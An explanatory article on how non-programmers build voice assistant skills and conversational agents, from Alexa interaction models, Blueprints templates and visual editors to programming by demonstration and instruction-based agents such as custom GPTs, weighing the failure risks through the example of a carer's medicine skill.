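# Voice assistant skills built by non-programmers: what low-code platforms allow, what goes wrong, and how user-built agents are checked

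## What a voice assistant skill is and who counts as an end-user builder

A voice assistant skill is a third-party program that a person uses by talking to a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa. Skills read out the news, run quizzes, order pizza and lock doors. Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills* likens them to apps, and Amazon runs a public store for them. Google had an equivalent, called actions, until it removed third-party voice apps in 2022.

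Building a voice assistant skill normally takes some programming, but templates, visual editors and, more recently, tools that accept plain-language instructions let people such as teachers, shopkeepers and those caring for a parent build one without it. These end-user builders often know their subject far better than a software company would, but they have usually had no training in testing or security.

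### One request, from speech to answer

In an invented example, Rosa is eighty-one and takes several medicines a day. Her son Daniel, who looks after her and cannot program, wants her to be able to ask the kitchen speaker which tablets to take and when. He names his skill "rosa's medicines". This is the skill's invocation name, which users say to open it. Amazon's rules in *Choose the Invocation Name for a Custom Skill* don't allow "rosa" alone, because a person's name needs other words with it. The name also cannot contain "Alexa", "skill" or a launch word such as "open" or "ask". Daniel cannot change the name once the skill has passed Amazon's review, called certification, and gone into the store.

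Rosa says, "Alexa, ask Rosa's Medicines when I take my metformin." "Alexa" is the wake word. According to Amazon's *What is the Alexa Skills Kit?*, the speaker streams her speech to Amazon's cloud, which interprets it. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and Alexa then picks the skill, in this case by its invocation name, "Rosa's Medicines". Rosa could also have said "Alexa, open Rosa's Medicines", or just the wake word and the name, and made her request afterwards. Alexa sometimes picks a skill when the user names none. Amazon's *Add New Signals to Your Skill* (2020) introduced a way for builders to supply sample phrases for such name-free requests, though Alexa can take up to 30 days to start considering them.

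With the skill chosen, Alexa has to work out what Rosa wants from it. For this it uses the skill's interaction model, which Daniel has written. The model lists the intents (the things a user may want), the slots (variables that capture a piece of speech, such as a name or a date) and sample phrases for each intent. Daniel's might look like this, with curly brackets around the slots:

| Intent | Slots | Sample phrases |
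|---|---|---|
| WhenToTake | medicine | "when do I take my {medicine}"; "what time is my {medicine}" |
| WhatIsDue | day, partOfDay | "what do I take on {day}"; "which tablets are due this {partOfDay}" |
| WhatIsItFor | medicine | "what is my {medicine} for"; "why do I take {medicine}" |

Each slot has a type. For "day", Daniel can use an Amazon type that converts "today" or "next Friday" into a date. For "medicine", he makes his own list and adds synonyms, so that "water tablet" is recognized as furosemide. Rosa's sentence matches WhenToTake, and "metformin" fills the "medicine" slot.

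A user's reply can trigger an intent without matching the builder's sample phrases word for word. According to *SkillScanner* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study of the code of Alexa skills, it only has to be close in meaning to one of them. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* advises builders to include as many representative phrases as possible. When a reply fits no intent, a fallback intent produces an apology and an invitation to try again.

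If Rosa had asked only when to take "my tablet", the slot would have been empty. If Daniel has marked the slot as required, Alexa asks a question he wrote, such as "Which tablet do you mean?", and keeps asking until the slot holds a valid value. He can also have Alexa read the value back for Rosa to confirm, which is sensible when two drugs have similar names.

Alexa now sends an ordinary web request over an encrypted connection to the back end, the code that decides what the skill answers. The request contains structured text that gives the intent as WhenToTake and the medicine as metformin. The back end has a function, called a handler, for each intent. Daniel's handler looks up metformin in his list and returns the sentence "One with breakfast and one with your evening meal." The sample reply in Amazon's *Host a Custom Skill as an AWS Lambda Function* also includes a line to speak if the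 user needs prompting again and a setting for whether the session ends. Alexa converts the sentence to speech in the same voice that gives Rosa the weather, so she can't tell from the sound that Daniel wrote it rather than Amazon.

Some skills need less than this. For jobs such as switching on a light, Amazon has already defined the phrases, and the user needs no invocation name. A skill like Daniel's needs a custom model, which Amazon describes as the most flexible and most complex kind.

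### Why it matters where the back end runs

Amazon hosts the interaction model for Daniel's skill, and the back end runs on a server that Daniel controls. No part of the skill is on the kitchen speaker or in the store.

The builder can host a skill's code in three ways, and he remains responsible for the code in all of them. He can run his own web service in any programming language, but then he must handle the security himself. Amazon's *Host a Custom Skill as a Web Service* requires him to check the digital signature on every request, to confirm that it came from Alexa, and to reject any request whose timestamp is off by more than 150 seconds. He can instead use Lambda, an Amazon service that runs code on demand and makes those checks unnecessary; the first million requests each month are free. Or he can choose an "Alexa-hosted" skill, for which Amazon provides the storage and the server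 and he edits the code in a browser.

Liao and colleagues point out that developers do not have to submit a skill's back-end code for certification. A reviewer can read the interaction model and talk to the skill, but cannot see the rules that produce its answers. Daniel could change "one with breakfast" to "two with breakfast" this evening without changing the store page or the interaction model. Outside researchers have the same problem. Earlier studies had to converse with skills or read their store listings, and Liao and colleagues got the code of 2,451 skills only because the builders had posted it on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

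Whatever Rosa says to fill a slot also goes to the builder's server, where the code can store it. In the example skill that Liao and colleagues analyze, a handler asks for the user's name and saves it to a database. If the user refuses, the skill asks for permission to get the name through Alexa, which also lets builders request addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and location. For a skill about medicines, the stored words would amount to a small health record held by the builder.

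Skills also need upkeep. Amazon warns that one of its deployment tools can replace a Lambda function with a new one under a different name and delete the old one, so any skill that still points to the old function stops working. If this happened to the skill Rosa uses, her speaker would still work, but she would get no answer about her tablets.

### Low-code and no-code

Without help, a non-programmer can make a skill's interaction model but not its back end. Amazon's developer console, the website where builders set up skills, lets Daniel make the interaction model with forms. He clicks to add an intent, types a name, and enters sample phrases one at a time. Amazon's instructions for the back end are written for builders who code in a language such as Python or Node.js. Daniel can write the prompts for missing slots in a form, but they work only if the back-end code returns an instruction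 that hands the conversation to Alexa. A tool for people like Daniel therefore has to supply a back end.

Low-code tools replace most programming with forms, diagrams or plain language; no-code tools replace all of it. The research firm Forrester picked the term "low-code" in 2014, and its analysts dislike treating the two as the same. Forrester's *Watch Your Language! “Low-Code” And “No-Code” Are Not The Same* calls no-code "an aspiration and only sometimes a reality". The firm's customers reported that they sometimes could not finish an app without code, even on powerful platforms, and the analysts warn of projects where 20% or 30% of the app needs it. The usual reasons were connections to other systems, custom interfaces and reports. Those findings concern business software in general, but the pattern carries over to voice skills. A list of medicines that Daniel types in himself needs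 no code, but a live link to the pharmacy's records would very likely need some.

Language models have moved this boundary. Pattnayak et al. (2025), in *Review of Tools for Zero-Code LLM Based Application Development*, describe a shift from drawing flowcharts to describing in words what the program should do. They argue that these descriptions can now express logic that older no-code tools could not. But the resulting programs are harder to test, because a language model may give slightly different outputs for similar inputs, whereas older no-code tools followed a fixed path.

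### Who is an end-user developer?

End-user development is the making or changing of software by people who are not professional programmers, for themselves or for others. This closely follows the standard definition that Lieberman, Paternó and colleagues gave in *End-User Development* (2006), which describes users "acting as non-professional software developers" who at some point create, modify or extend a piece of software. "Acting as" describes a role, so a person can take it up and leave it.

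Lieberman and colleagues also distinguish parameterisation, in which the user chooses among behaviours the software already has, from program creation and modification, in which the user makes something it did not have before. They count only the second as end-user development proper. Filling in a skill template falls between the two. Picking a theme and a greeting is parameterisation. But if Daniel types thirty questions and thirty answers about his mother's tablets into a ready-made form, he has written most of what Rosa will ever hear from the skill, and it seems odd to say that he only adjusted a setting. Lieberman and colleagues leave room for such cases, because they want tools to offer a "gentle slope" on which a user starts by setting parameters, as in a template, then combines components and finally programs new ones.

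*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, by Ko, Abraham and colleagues, offers a rival definition based on intent, regardless of the programmer's experience or choice of tool. End-user programming is done for a result that is mainly for personal use, while professional programming produces code for others, paid or not. A veteran developer who writes a throwaway script to find a bug is therefore doing end-user programming. Another of the paper's examples, a caretaker who writes a script to help a person with cognitive disabilities live more independently, is close to Daniel's case.

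These definitions classify two example cases differently. Suppose a doctor who has never programmed builds a skill about blood pressure in a visual editor and publishes it for anyone to use. The doctor is an end-user developer by Lieberman and colleagues' definition, but the work is not end-user programming by Ko and colleagues' definition, because the skill is for the public. Now suppose a professional programmer fills in a quiz template for a child's birthday party. Ko and colleagues would probably count this as end-user programming, since the quiz is for the family and their idea of a program is broad enough to include the timer settings on a video recorder. It is not end-user development by the plain definition above, because the builder programs for a living, and Lieberman and colleagues might well call it parameterisation.

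A builder's training, tool and audience vary independently, so neither using a no-code tool nor building for the public determines whether someone is an end-user developer. Batalas, Lykourentzou and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering End-User Development Definitions*, go further and object to defining end-user development as the opposite of professional work. They would look at the task and at how technical the platform requires it to be. That is a fair criticism of the label, but whether a builder has learned to test software still affects what goes wrong. Training is therefore worth keeping in the definition, provided that tool and audience are mentioned separately each time.

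The available evidence rarely allows this. According to Liao and colleagues, a skill's store page shows its name, category, description, privacy policy and permissions. None of those fields records the builder's training or tool, so a study that samples the store mixes the doctor, the programmer and large companies. Surveys are skewed in a different way. Liao and colleagues contacted developers through addresses listed in the US store, and the 34 who gave usable answers had built more than five skills each on average, so they are not much like Daniel.

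### A household, an organisation, the public

Audience deserves the most attention of the three because a skill's requirements depend on who will use it. Ko and colleagues treat audience as a continuum, with no sharp line between a program for five people and one for fifty. As the number of intended users grows, the builder has to plan for more varied needs, and design and testing matter more. Three points on this continuum are useful for describing skills.

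As long as Rosa's Medicines serves one household, Daniel knows the user, the tablets and the doses, so he has a decent chance of noticing a wrong answer. He doesn't need the public store or its certification, so nobody else checks his work. Mistakes can still cause harm. Ko and colleagues warn that software that end users set up to monitor non-critical medical conditions can cause unnecessary pain or discomfort to the people who rely on it.

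Suppose a care home wants a private version of the skill for forty residents. Amazon's Alexa Smart Properties service lets hotels, apartment blocks and senior-living homes manage many devices at once. The question "When do I take my metformin?" would now have up to forty correct answers, so the skill must identify who is asking. Someone also has to update the medication list whenever a prescription changes. Although the residents did not choose the builder, they know which organisation to complain to.

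If Daniel publishes the skill, strangers will use it, and he cannot know their doses. His sentence about breakfast and the evening meal, which is correct for Rosa, becomes medical advice to them. Amazon's certification and content rules will then apply. A builder may not have planned to share a skill at first. Ko and colleagues observe that a program written for one person may turn out to be useful to others, and that its untested code then needs serious attention.

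### The setting in 2026

Most research on skills describes the original Alexa, but Amazon has since released Alexa+, a version based on large language models. In April 2024, as it was ending monthly payments to the builders of popular skills, Amazon said that over 160,000 skills were available (The Star, *Amazon to stop paying developers to create apps for Alexa*). It made Alexa+ generally available in the United States in February 2026, for $19.99 a month or at no extra cost to Prime members (Amazon, 2026). The original Alexa still accepts new skills, but Amazon decides which old ones people can open by name on Alexa+ (Yoshitake, 2025, *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*).

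The new assistant is extended through add-ons. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-ons* explains that users don't need an invocation name. When a user asks for Thai food, Alexa+ looks for an add-on that can deliver it. The builder implements an interface that Amazon has predefined for a type of business, such as restaurant reservations, travel booking or home services, and supplies logos, descriptions and settings. In July 2026, Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* announced another route that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. This route was still in preview, and Amazon addressed it to brands that provide services. Canva, Lyft and Virgin Atlantic were among the first companies to sign up. Daniel could still build Rosa's Medicines for the original Alexa, but nothing in the add-on programme is aimed at a carer like him.

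## Building from templates and visual conversation editors

Daniel can write an interaction model in Amazon's console, but he still needs a back end for Rosa's Medicines. Two kinds of tool can supply one without programming. Alexa Skill Blueprints is an Amazon website where he fills in the blanks in a template. Visual conversation editors, such as Storyline and Voiceflow, take more work but let him build a much wider range of skills. He draws the conversation as linked blocks, and the editor turns the drawing into a skill.

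### Filling in a template

Blueprints has no template for medicines, but Daniel could adapt Babysitter, a template listed in Amazon's *Skill Blueprints* that helps a sitter find things and remember steps. Paul Burden, whose organisation installs Amazon's Echo speakers for older and blind people, had a similar idea when Blueprints appeared. In Voicebot's *Alexa Skill Blueprints* (2018), he proposed turning his cheat sheet for caregivers into a question-and-answer skill that would include information about the patient.

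Daniel replaces the template's sample content. In one box he types "When do I take my metformin?" and in another "One with breakfast and one with your evening meal." He does the same for every other question, then names the skill. Amazon's *Make your skill* recommends two or three simple words and warns that Alexa is still learning first and last names, so "my tablets" might work better than "Rosa's medicines". According to Amazon's *Frequently asked questions*, the skill is ready in a few minutes on devices registered to the builder's account, so Daniel has to build it under the account that Rosa's speaker uses or send her a link.

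Amazon supplies everything else. If the skill works like the Houseguest template described in Android Central's *Amazon's now letting anyone create custom questions/responses for Alexa*, its introduction suggests some questions. Rosa's question then goes to a back end that Amazon wrote. Steve Rabuchin, an Amazon vice president, told GeekWire in 2019 that builders put things into fields "and there'll be a response". Daniel doesn't write any code, so he can't make a programming error. But he also can't add features later, because Amazon's developer console doesn't let builders edit skills made with Blueprints.

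The form's main limit is that it stores whole questions. One intent with a slot covered every medicine in Daniel's interaction model, but the form needs twelve entries for six medicines if Rosa wants to know when to take each one and what it is for. Amazon also tells users of question-and-answer skills to ask exactly the questions that the builder typed. If Rosa says "What time is my metformin?", she may get no answer until Daniel finds her wording in the Alexa app's history and adds it to the form.

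Daniel also can't write rules, so the skill will give the same typed answer to "Which tablets are due this evening?" every day, even though the right answer may change. Amazon has built some of this logic into other templates, such as Chore Chart, which schedules and tracks weekly chores. Daniel could enter each tablet as a chore for Rosa, but he can use only one template per skill, so that skill couldn't also explain what furosemide is for.

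A few Blueprints templates accept more than typed text. Story templates can have blanks that listeners fill in, which is the closest Blueprints comes to offering slots. Universities, religious groups and bloggers can enter the web address of an audio feed, and the skill then plays new recordings automatically.

### From household use to the public store

Amazon launched Blueprints in the United States in April 2018 with more than 20 templates. Crum (2018) announced in *Personalize Your Alexa Experience in Minutes with Alexa Skill Blueprints* that the skills were for personal use only and would not appear in the store. Amazon later let builders share a skill through a link. Recipients can pass the link on, and a builder can only revoke access for everyone at once. If Daniel sent his sister a link to Rosa's medicine list, he would lose some control over who heard it.

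On 13 February 2019, Amazon opened the US store to these skills. Neither Crum (2019), in *Now Anyone Can Use Alexa Skill Blueprints to Create and Publish*, nor Amazon's instructions for Australian builders, *Publish your skill to the Alexa Skills Store*, named a template that had to stay private. The restrictions in these sources concern content. Builders need proof of their right to use a brand name, for example, and Rabuchin told GeekWire that they could not use foul language or reprogram Alexa's weather and news. Templates were the easier route for children's skills. According to Amazon's *How to Create a Child-Directed Skill* (2021), automated checks might block a custom skill for children until the developer got approval, but any developer could make one with Blueprints.

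Amazon told GeekWire in 2019 that customers had made "millions" of skills with Blueprints and had used them millions of times, but declined to give exact figures. If both totals were in the low millions, the average skill was used only a few times, which would fit a birthday quiz or a list of family jokes.

Very few of these skills reached the public. Voicebot's *More Than 1,000 Alexa Skill Blueprints Have Been Launched as Publicly Available* (2019) estimated that builders published just over 1,000 between the day the store began accepting Blueprints skills and 26 May 2019. Voicebot based this on unnamed industry sources, who said Blueprints accounted for over 25% of new US skills, and applied that share to the roughly 4,000 skills added in the period. The store gained 39 skills a day both before and after the change, because builders using other methods published only 29 a day afterwards.

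The share of template-built skills in a study of the store depends on which skills it sampled. Templates would have accounted for about one in four skills in a sample of new US skills from that spring, but fewer than one in fifty in a sample of the whole US store, which then held about 62,000 skills. Neither sample would have included the private skills that made up nearly all of Blueprints' use.

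### Blueprints in 2026

Blueprints still operates. In March 2026 its website offered 69 templates to use, share or publish, and *Choose a blueprint*, an Amazon help page for British users, was still online in August. Amazon's list of discontinued Alexa features, *Deprecated Features*, updated on 14 July 2026, includes the skill templates for Alexa Smart Properties but not Blueprints. Amazon withdrew those templates in November 2024, so a care home can no longer use one to start its version of Rosa's Medicines.

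A template listed on the Blueprints site may not fully work. The site still lists a Game Show template in which players buzz in with Echo Buttons, although Amazon removed the interfaces for Echo Button skills in June 2020.

It is unclear whether Blueprints skills run on Alexa+. Neither Yoshitake's announcement nor Amazon's July 2026 post mentions Blueprints. Aiir, a company that provides skills for radio stations, has a help page called *Skills on Alexa+* that quotes a warning from Amazon during early access that "not all features/Skills will be compatible or work properly". Daniel would have to try his skill on Rosa's speaker, and the original Alexa would be the safer choice until he had.

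### Drawing the conversation

Storyline's two founders had built chat and voice applications for clients. One of them, Vasili Shynkarenka, could write dialogue but could not code, so he had to hand each design to a developer. According to Amazon's description from around 2018, a new Storyline skill started with one message and intents for "help" and "stop". The person building it dragged in more messages and intents, added conditions to branch the conversation, and played the result in a browser.

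Voiceflow works in a similar way. The builder writes what the speaker should say, lists possible replies and draws lines between the blocks. *Alexa Development with Voiceflow for Newcomers*, a tutorial from 2020, also covers variables that keep their values between sessions, calls to web services, and reminders, for which the user has to give permission. In such an editor, Daniel might build Rosa's Medicines from these blocks:

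1. **Listen.** The sample phrase "when do I take my {medicine}" captures the name of a tablet.
2. **Outside call.** The skill asks the pharmacy's web service for the current instructions and puts them in a variable.
3. **Condition.** If the medicine is taken once a day and the variable "lastTaken" holds today's date, the conversation goes to "You've already had that one today." Otherwise it continues to the next block.
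4. **Message.** The skill reads out the instructions and asks, "Have you taken it now?"
5. **Store.** If Rosa answers yes, the skill sets "lastTaken" to today's date.

The editor then splits the drawing into two parts. The sample phrases become intents and slots in an interaction model, which the tool uploads to Amazon. In Storyline, the builder started the upload by clicking "Upload to Alexa". The messages, conditions, variables and calls to outside services become the back end. When Rosa speaks, the back end finds her place in the conversation, follows the matching line in the drawing and returns the next message.

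According to the Voiceflow tutorial, builders cannot see the back-end code but don't need to, because the skills work straight away. But builders depend on the tool's owner to keep the service running, and Voiceflow has since stopped hosting Alexa skills.

Non-programmers have built working skills with these editors. Adva Levin made her first skill, Kids Court, entirely in Storyline, and it won the grand prize in an Amazon contest for children's skills. The Voiceflow tutorial comes from a 2020 online hackathon on wellbeing, where many participants had never written code and every team produced a prototype that worked on an Echo. However, a prize-winner is unusual, and the hackathon teams had live tutorials and only needed a prototype.

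### What each added power can break

Each thing that an editor adds to a question-and-answer template creates a new way for the skill to fail:

| Feature | Question-and-answer template | Visual editor | New way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Rosa can say | The questions Daniel typed | Varied phrases, with slots | Alexa matches the wrong intent or medicine |
| How the skill picks an answer | One fixed answer per question | Conditions choose a branch | A branch is wrong, or leads nowhere |
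| What it remembers | Only what Daniel typed | Values saved between sessions | A saved value is wrong or out of date |
| Where information comes from | Daniel | Daniel and web services | The service fails or sends something unexpected |

Freer speech causes problems even when Alexa recognizes every word. A person talking to a skill can say anything at any time, while a person using a screen can press only the buttons the builder provides. The Voiceflow tutorial calls error handling one of the hardest parts of building a skill and advises spending a lot of time looking for places where the conversation gets stuck. If Rosa answers "Have you taken it now?" with "I think so", Daniel needs to have drawn a line in the editor for that reply.

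Conditions make testing harder because their combinations multiply. Daniel can check twelve typed answers by asking twelve questions, but a skill with ten independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. He is unlikely to try them all, and a dangerous one may be rare.

Stored data can be wrong even when the drawing is correct. Suppose Rosa says yes and then drops the tablet, or a visitor answers for her. The skill will later tell her she has already taken it. A plain question-and-answer skill cannot make this mistake, because it does not record what she has taken.

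A skill that calls an outside service can fail when someone else changes that service. If the pharmacy renames a field in its data, the skill might read out a sentence with the dose missing. Even a skill built from a template can play recordings made after Amazon reviewed it, if it uses an audio feed.

The two kinds of tool also handle changes after publication differently. A Blueprints builder who edits a published skill has to resubmit it, and users keep the old version until Amazon approves the new one. Storyline let writers change a skill's content immediately, without new certification, and Levin updated her greeting this way every day. If Daniel had published his skill with Storyline, he could correct a wrong dose immediately, but he could also introduce one just as quickly.

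Extra features can also prevent errors. When Rosa's doctor changes a dose, the typed answer in a template stays wrong until Daniel remembers to edit it, whereas a working link to the pharmacy would give the new dose. With slots, a skill can recognize a question that an exact-match form would miss. But each added feature gives the builder something else to test, and it is worth adding only if it prevents more harm than it causes. For Rosa, a slot for the medicine's name is probably worth adding. A record of what she has taken may not be, because a false "yes" could make her miss a dose.

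### Methods for guiding domain experts

A visual editor handles the code but gives little help with designing a conversation. *Leveraging Low Code Development of Smart Personal Assistants* (Elshan, Ebel and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called SPADE for domain experts who do not program. The method draws on earlier research and on interviews with four experienced developers and 24 educators who had used low-code tools but had no programming background.

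SPADE has twelve activities, and the first five come before any building. The builder studies the users' needs and checks that an assistant suits them, lists requirements, plans the conversation, chooses a personality and picks a platform. The next three are collecting words users are likely to say, building and testing a draft, and deciding what to change. The last four are technical testing, testing with users, corrections and upkeep. Collecting Rosa's words might help Daniel most, since he would learn that she says "water tablet" before the skill failed to recognise it.

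Elshan and colleagues showed the method to 39 domain experts, revised it after their comments, and then followed its use at two companies. At a smart-home company, two marketing specialists worked with a product manager to build an Alexa skill that explained devices such as ovens. Four support employees tested it and found that Alexa had trouble with the invocation name "smart home technology assistant", that the instructions were too long to remember, and that about 20 joke intents interfered with the skill. The team shortened the name and the instructions and removed the jokes.

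Next, 32 people with no experience of smart homes or voice assistants used the skill for 20 minutes. They then answered an average of four out of five questions about the devices correctly and rated their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5. The team decided that the instructions needed no further changes. That accuracy may be good enough for an oven timer, but a medicine skill would not be ready to use if people still got one question in five wrong.

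Three employees at a finance company built a text chatbot to collect colleagues' feedback on IT projects. Twenty colleagues tested prototypes, and another 20 rated the finished version 4.6 out of 5 and preferred it to the existing process on almost every measure. In a separate evaluation, 38 educators without programming experience found the method useful.

These results show that people without a programming background can produce assistants that users like. They are weaker evidence of how much SPADE helped, because neither company had another team build the same assistant without it. The smart-home team also used an Amazon software kit with Node.js, a programming environment, and the project account does not explain how people with no programming knowledge used these tools.

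*A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of adapting one agent to different kinds of user. Its example is a gym assistant that gives set answers about training and nutrition and uses a language model for all other questions. One user is elderly, speaks only their native language and prefers simple spoken answers. Another is paraplegic and must not get lower-body exercises.

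The designer draws the basic agent as linked states, much as in Voiceflow, and describes each kind of user in a separate diagram. The designer then uses a form to set how the agent should adapt, for example with simpler language or slower speech. Before the agent goes live, a language model rewrites the prewritten answers for each kind of user. It makes one kind of change at a time, such as translating or shortening the text, and the designer can check and correct the results. Once the agent is running, ordinary code controls features such as the speed of the voice. For open questions, the software adds instructions about the user to the language model's prompt, and a second model can check the reply.

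The manual check would matter a great deal for Rosa's Medicines. A language model asked to shorten "One with breakfast and one with your evening meal" might write "Take two a day", and Rosa could take both at breakfast. Daniel could catch this mistake before she heard it if the answer was written in advance, but not if the model wrote it while she was using the skill.

Conrardy and colleagues tested the tool with eight people, four with experience in software development and modelling and four with little or no programming experience. Each participant received written instructions and a ready-made gym agent. They created the two user profiles, set the adaptations, compared the rewritten answers with the originals and tried the result. On a standard usability questionnaire, the non-technical group rated the tool 78.75 out of 100 and the technical group rated it 92.5. The non-technical group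 also gave it a lower score for perceived ease of use, 71.6 compared with 96.6.

The two groups took similar amounts of time, averaging about 43 minutes for the non-technical group and 40 for the technical group. Conrardy and colleagues describe the difference in interventions as very low, at 3.75 per person for the non-technical group and 2.25 for the technical group. But the non-technical group still had two-thirds more interventions, about one every eleven and a half minutes, while following instructions and without having to design the agent themselves. Conrardy and colleagues acknowledge that the participants knew the study's supervisor, which may have raised their ratings. The pilot measured how people felt about the tool and how they got on with it, but not whether the adapted answers were right, including whether the agent ever recommended leg exercises to the paraplegic user.

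## Building by demonstration or by plain-language instructions

With a visual editor, Daniel doesn't have to write code, but he still has to foresee every turn of the conversation and draw it. Two other methods rely on things he can already do. In programming by demonstration, he carries out a task once on a website, and software turns the recording into a program. With plain-language instructions, he writes down how an agent should behave, and a language model reads that text again in each conversation.

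### Recording a task on a website

*Towards A Virtual Assistant That Can Be Taught New Tasks* (2016) describes Helpa, an assistant that people taught by demonstration. Users could teach it many tasks in less than a minute each, but the tasks could not include branches. For example, Helpa could not learn to do one thing if a price was high and another if it was low.

*Multi-Modal End-User Programming of Web-Based Virtual Assistant Skills* (Fischer, Campagna and colleagues, 2020) describes VASH, a prototype for the Chrome browser that adds conditions and loops. The user clicks, types and copies as usual while speaking short commands, and VASH translates both into a programming language that the user doesn't need to know about. The user starts the finished skill by voice, but it runs on the user's own computer, not on Alexa.

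VASH needs the spoken commands because a recording leaves out the user's reasons. If someone sorts Italian restaurants by rating and clicks on the first one, the recording alone doesn't show whether they wanted that particular restaurant or whichever one had the best rating.

In the paper's longest example, Bob has taken up baking and wants to know what a recipe will cost:

1. Bob copies the name of a recipe and says "Start recording recipe". He opens a recipe website, pastes the name into the search box and clicks on the first result.
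2. He needs a price for each ingredient, so he records a second program inside the first. He copies the first ingredient, says "Start recording price", opens Walmart's website, pastes the ingredient into the search box and selects the price of the top result. Then he says "Return this value" and "Stop recording".
3. Back on the recipe page, he selects the whole list of ingredients and says "Run price with this". VASH runs the price program once for each ingredient, which is a loop, and shows him the prices.
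4. He says "Calculate the sum of this", "Return the sum" and "Stop recording".

Bob can now run the skill on any recipe on that site because VASH has made the recipe's name a parameter, a value that can differ each time. VASH does this when the user copies text in the browser before the recording starts and pastes it during the recording. If the user copies the text during the recording, VASH stores its place on the page and reads whatever is there on later runs. Text from outside the browser stays fixed, so if Daniel pasted "metformin" from a Word document, his program would look up metformin every time, whatever Rosa asked about.

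Users also add conditions by speaking. They can tell VASH to run a program only on the numbers in a list that are above 98.6, or to run it at a set time each day. Each condition can make only one comparison, and there is no "else". Because users record with real values, they can only show what to do in the case that applies at that moment. If the pharmacy's website shows today that a prescription is ready, Daniel can't show VASH what to do when it isn't.

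VASH also runs programs during the recording, so the user can see the results and continue. Each time the user says "run", it replays the current recording from the beginning. Fischer and colleagues consider this slightly inefficient. It could cause a more serious problem if an earlier step places an order or sends a message, because the replay might repeat that action.

### What the VASH studies measured

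Fischer and colleagues surveyed 37 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about what they wanted to automate. The participants had varied programming experience and made 71 usable suggestions. About three-quarters of the suggestions needed a loop, a condition or a trigger, and a third involved websites with a login, such as a pharmacy's. VASH could handle 81% overall, and most of the rest needed charts. The 81% is probably an overestimate, because the participants had just seen what VASH could do when they made their suggestions.

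The same people then tried five exercises on demonstration websites. For each, they watched a video, repeated what it showed and did a different task that used the same feature. They completed 94% of the tasks, and 75% of the participants found VASH easy to use.

A second group of 14 people used real websites over a video call. They averaged a week's temperatures, filled shopping carts and set up an alert for a falling share price. All of them finished, and they reported a workload that did not differ significantly from that of doing the same tasks by hand. Fischer and colleagues take this to suggest that recording a skill is no harder than doing the task. But a study of 14 people can easily miss a real difference, and only 46% of this group found VASH easy to use. They also followed a script, so they did not have to work out what to record.

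These studies show that people can learn the commands, but did not test whether the skills still worked a month later. A recorded skill finds each button or price through labels in the web page's code or, failing that, through its position, so it can fail if the website's owner changes the layout. Users cannot edit a recorded skill, so Daniel would have to record it again. He would also have to remember the exact wording of the commands, which participants found hard. Some websites, including Gmail and Facebook, may block VASH because they try to detect automated visitors.

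### Turning web pages into Alexa answers

VASH can act on a website, for example by filling a shopping cart. *End-User Development of Voice User Interfaces based on Web content*, by Ripa, Torre and colleagues, describes a more limited system that reads parts of web pages aloud on an Amazon Echo.

In SkillMaker, a Chrome extension, the builder selects part of a web page, such as a headline, and labels it, for example as a title. The builder can include similar items on the same page, such as the other headlines in a news section. SkillMaker saves the location of each selection as a "content block". The builder then drags the blocks into a flowchart to set their order, and chooses whether Alexa should read only the titles and whether it should ask before moving on.

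A single Alexa skill called SkillHub runs all these flowcharts. When the user says a flowchart's name, SkillHub fetches the web pages, extracts the current text and reads it out. In one example, the builder selected the temperature and humidity on a weather website, and the Echo answered "22, humidity 65%". SkillHub picks up each new flowchart automatically, so the builder doesn't need to write a back end or create a new Alexa skill.

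SkillMaker handles changes to websites better than VASH. If it can no longer find a content block, it marks the block in red, and the builder can select the content again or replace it with content from another site. But this warning may miss some errors. If a weather website moved its "feels like" temperature to where the real temperature used to be, SkillMaker might accept that number and show no warning.

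Ripa and colleagues built news and weather skills as case studies and report that each took only a few minutes. They did not test the tool with other users, so the study shows that the design works but not that someone like Daniel could use it.

### Agents defined by written instructions

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* gives two ways to make one. The builder can describe it in a chat and let ChatGPT draft the settings, or fill in the settings directly. Neither method involves recording or drawing anything.

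The most important setting is the instructions, which apply to every conversation. For Rosa's Medicines, Daniel might write: "Answer only from the attached list. Read out the dose and the time exactly as written. If a medicine is not on the list, tell Rosa to ring the pharmacy." He would upload the list as a reference file. A GPT can have up to 20 files, and OpenAI advises builders to put information in the files and rules in the instructions.

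For tasks with several steps, OpenAI suggests instructions in the form "When X happens, do Y". Voiceflow runs similar-looking conditions as code, but a GPT's language model has to interpret the sentence, detect whether X has happened and then produce Y, and it can go wrong at any of these steps.

A builder can connect a GPT to other services through either "apps" or "actions", but not both. Apps are services that the user has already connected to ChatGPT, such as an email account. Actions call an outside service that the builder specifies, which could be a pharmacy's system if the pharmacy offers access. The builder can also turn on web search, image generation and data analysis. OpenAI's list of settings does not include a choice of voice.

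According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, each conversation with a GPT starts without memory of earlier ones, and builders cannot read users' conversations. The GPT would therefore have no record that Rosa had taken her morning tablet unless an outside service kept one. Keeping conversations from builders protects Rosa's privacy, but Daniel would learn about a wrong answer only if she told him.

OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which can combine written instructions, reference files and connections to other services. People with personal accounts can no longer create custom GPTs, although existing ones still work. Most Enterprise customers lost the ability to create them on 26 October 2026, and the standard retirement date is 11 December.

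According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, builders still work in plain language, describing what they want in a chat with a tool called Plugin Creator. OpenAI's example is a plugin that collects project news from two workplace services and drafts a weekly update. The instructions inside a plugin are called skills, but these are agent skills (packages of written guidance for a language model), not voice skills. Once a user has installed a plugin, ChatGPT uses it automatically whenever it seems relevant, whereas a custom GPT has to be opened or mentioned by name. With a plugin, the model can therefore also make mistakes about when to use it.

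### A voice agent made in a dashboard

ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech software, offers a similar way to build agents that talk. A builder following ElevenLabs' *Quickstart* starts with a blank template on a website and fills in these settings:

- **First message.** The agent speaks this greeting at the start of the conversation.
- **System prompt.** These are the instructions. ElevenLabs gives a sample that begins by telling the model that it is a friendly and efficient assistant for a company, then lists its tasks.
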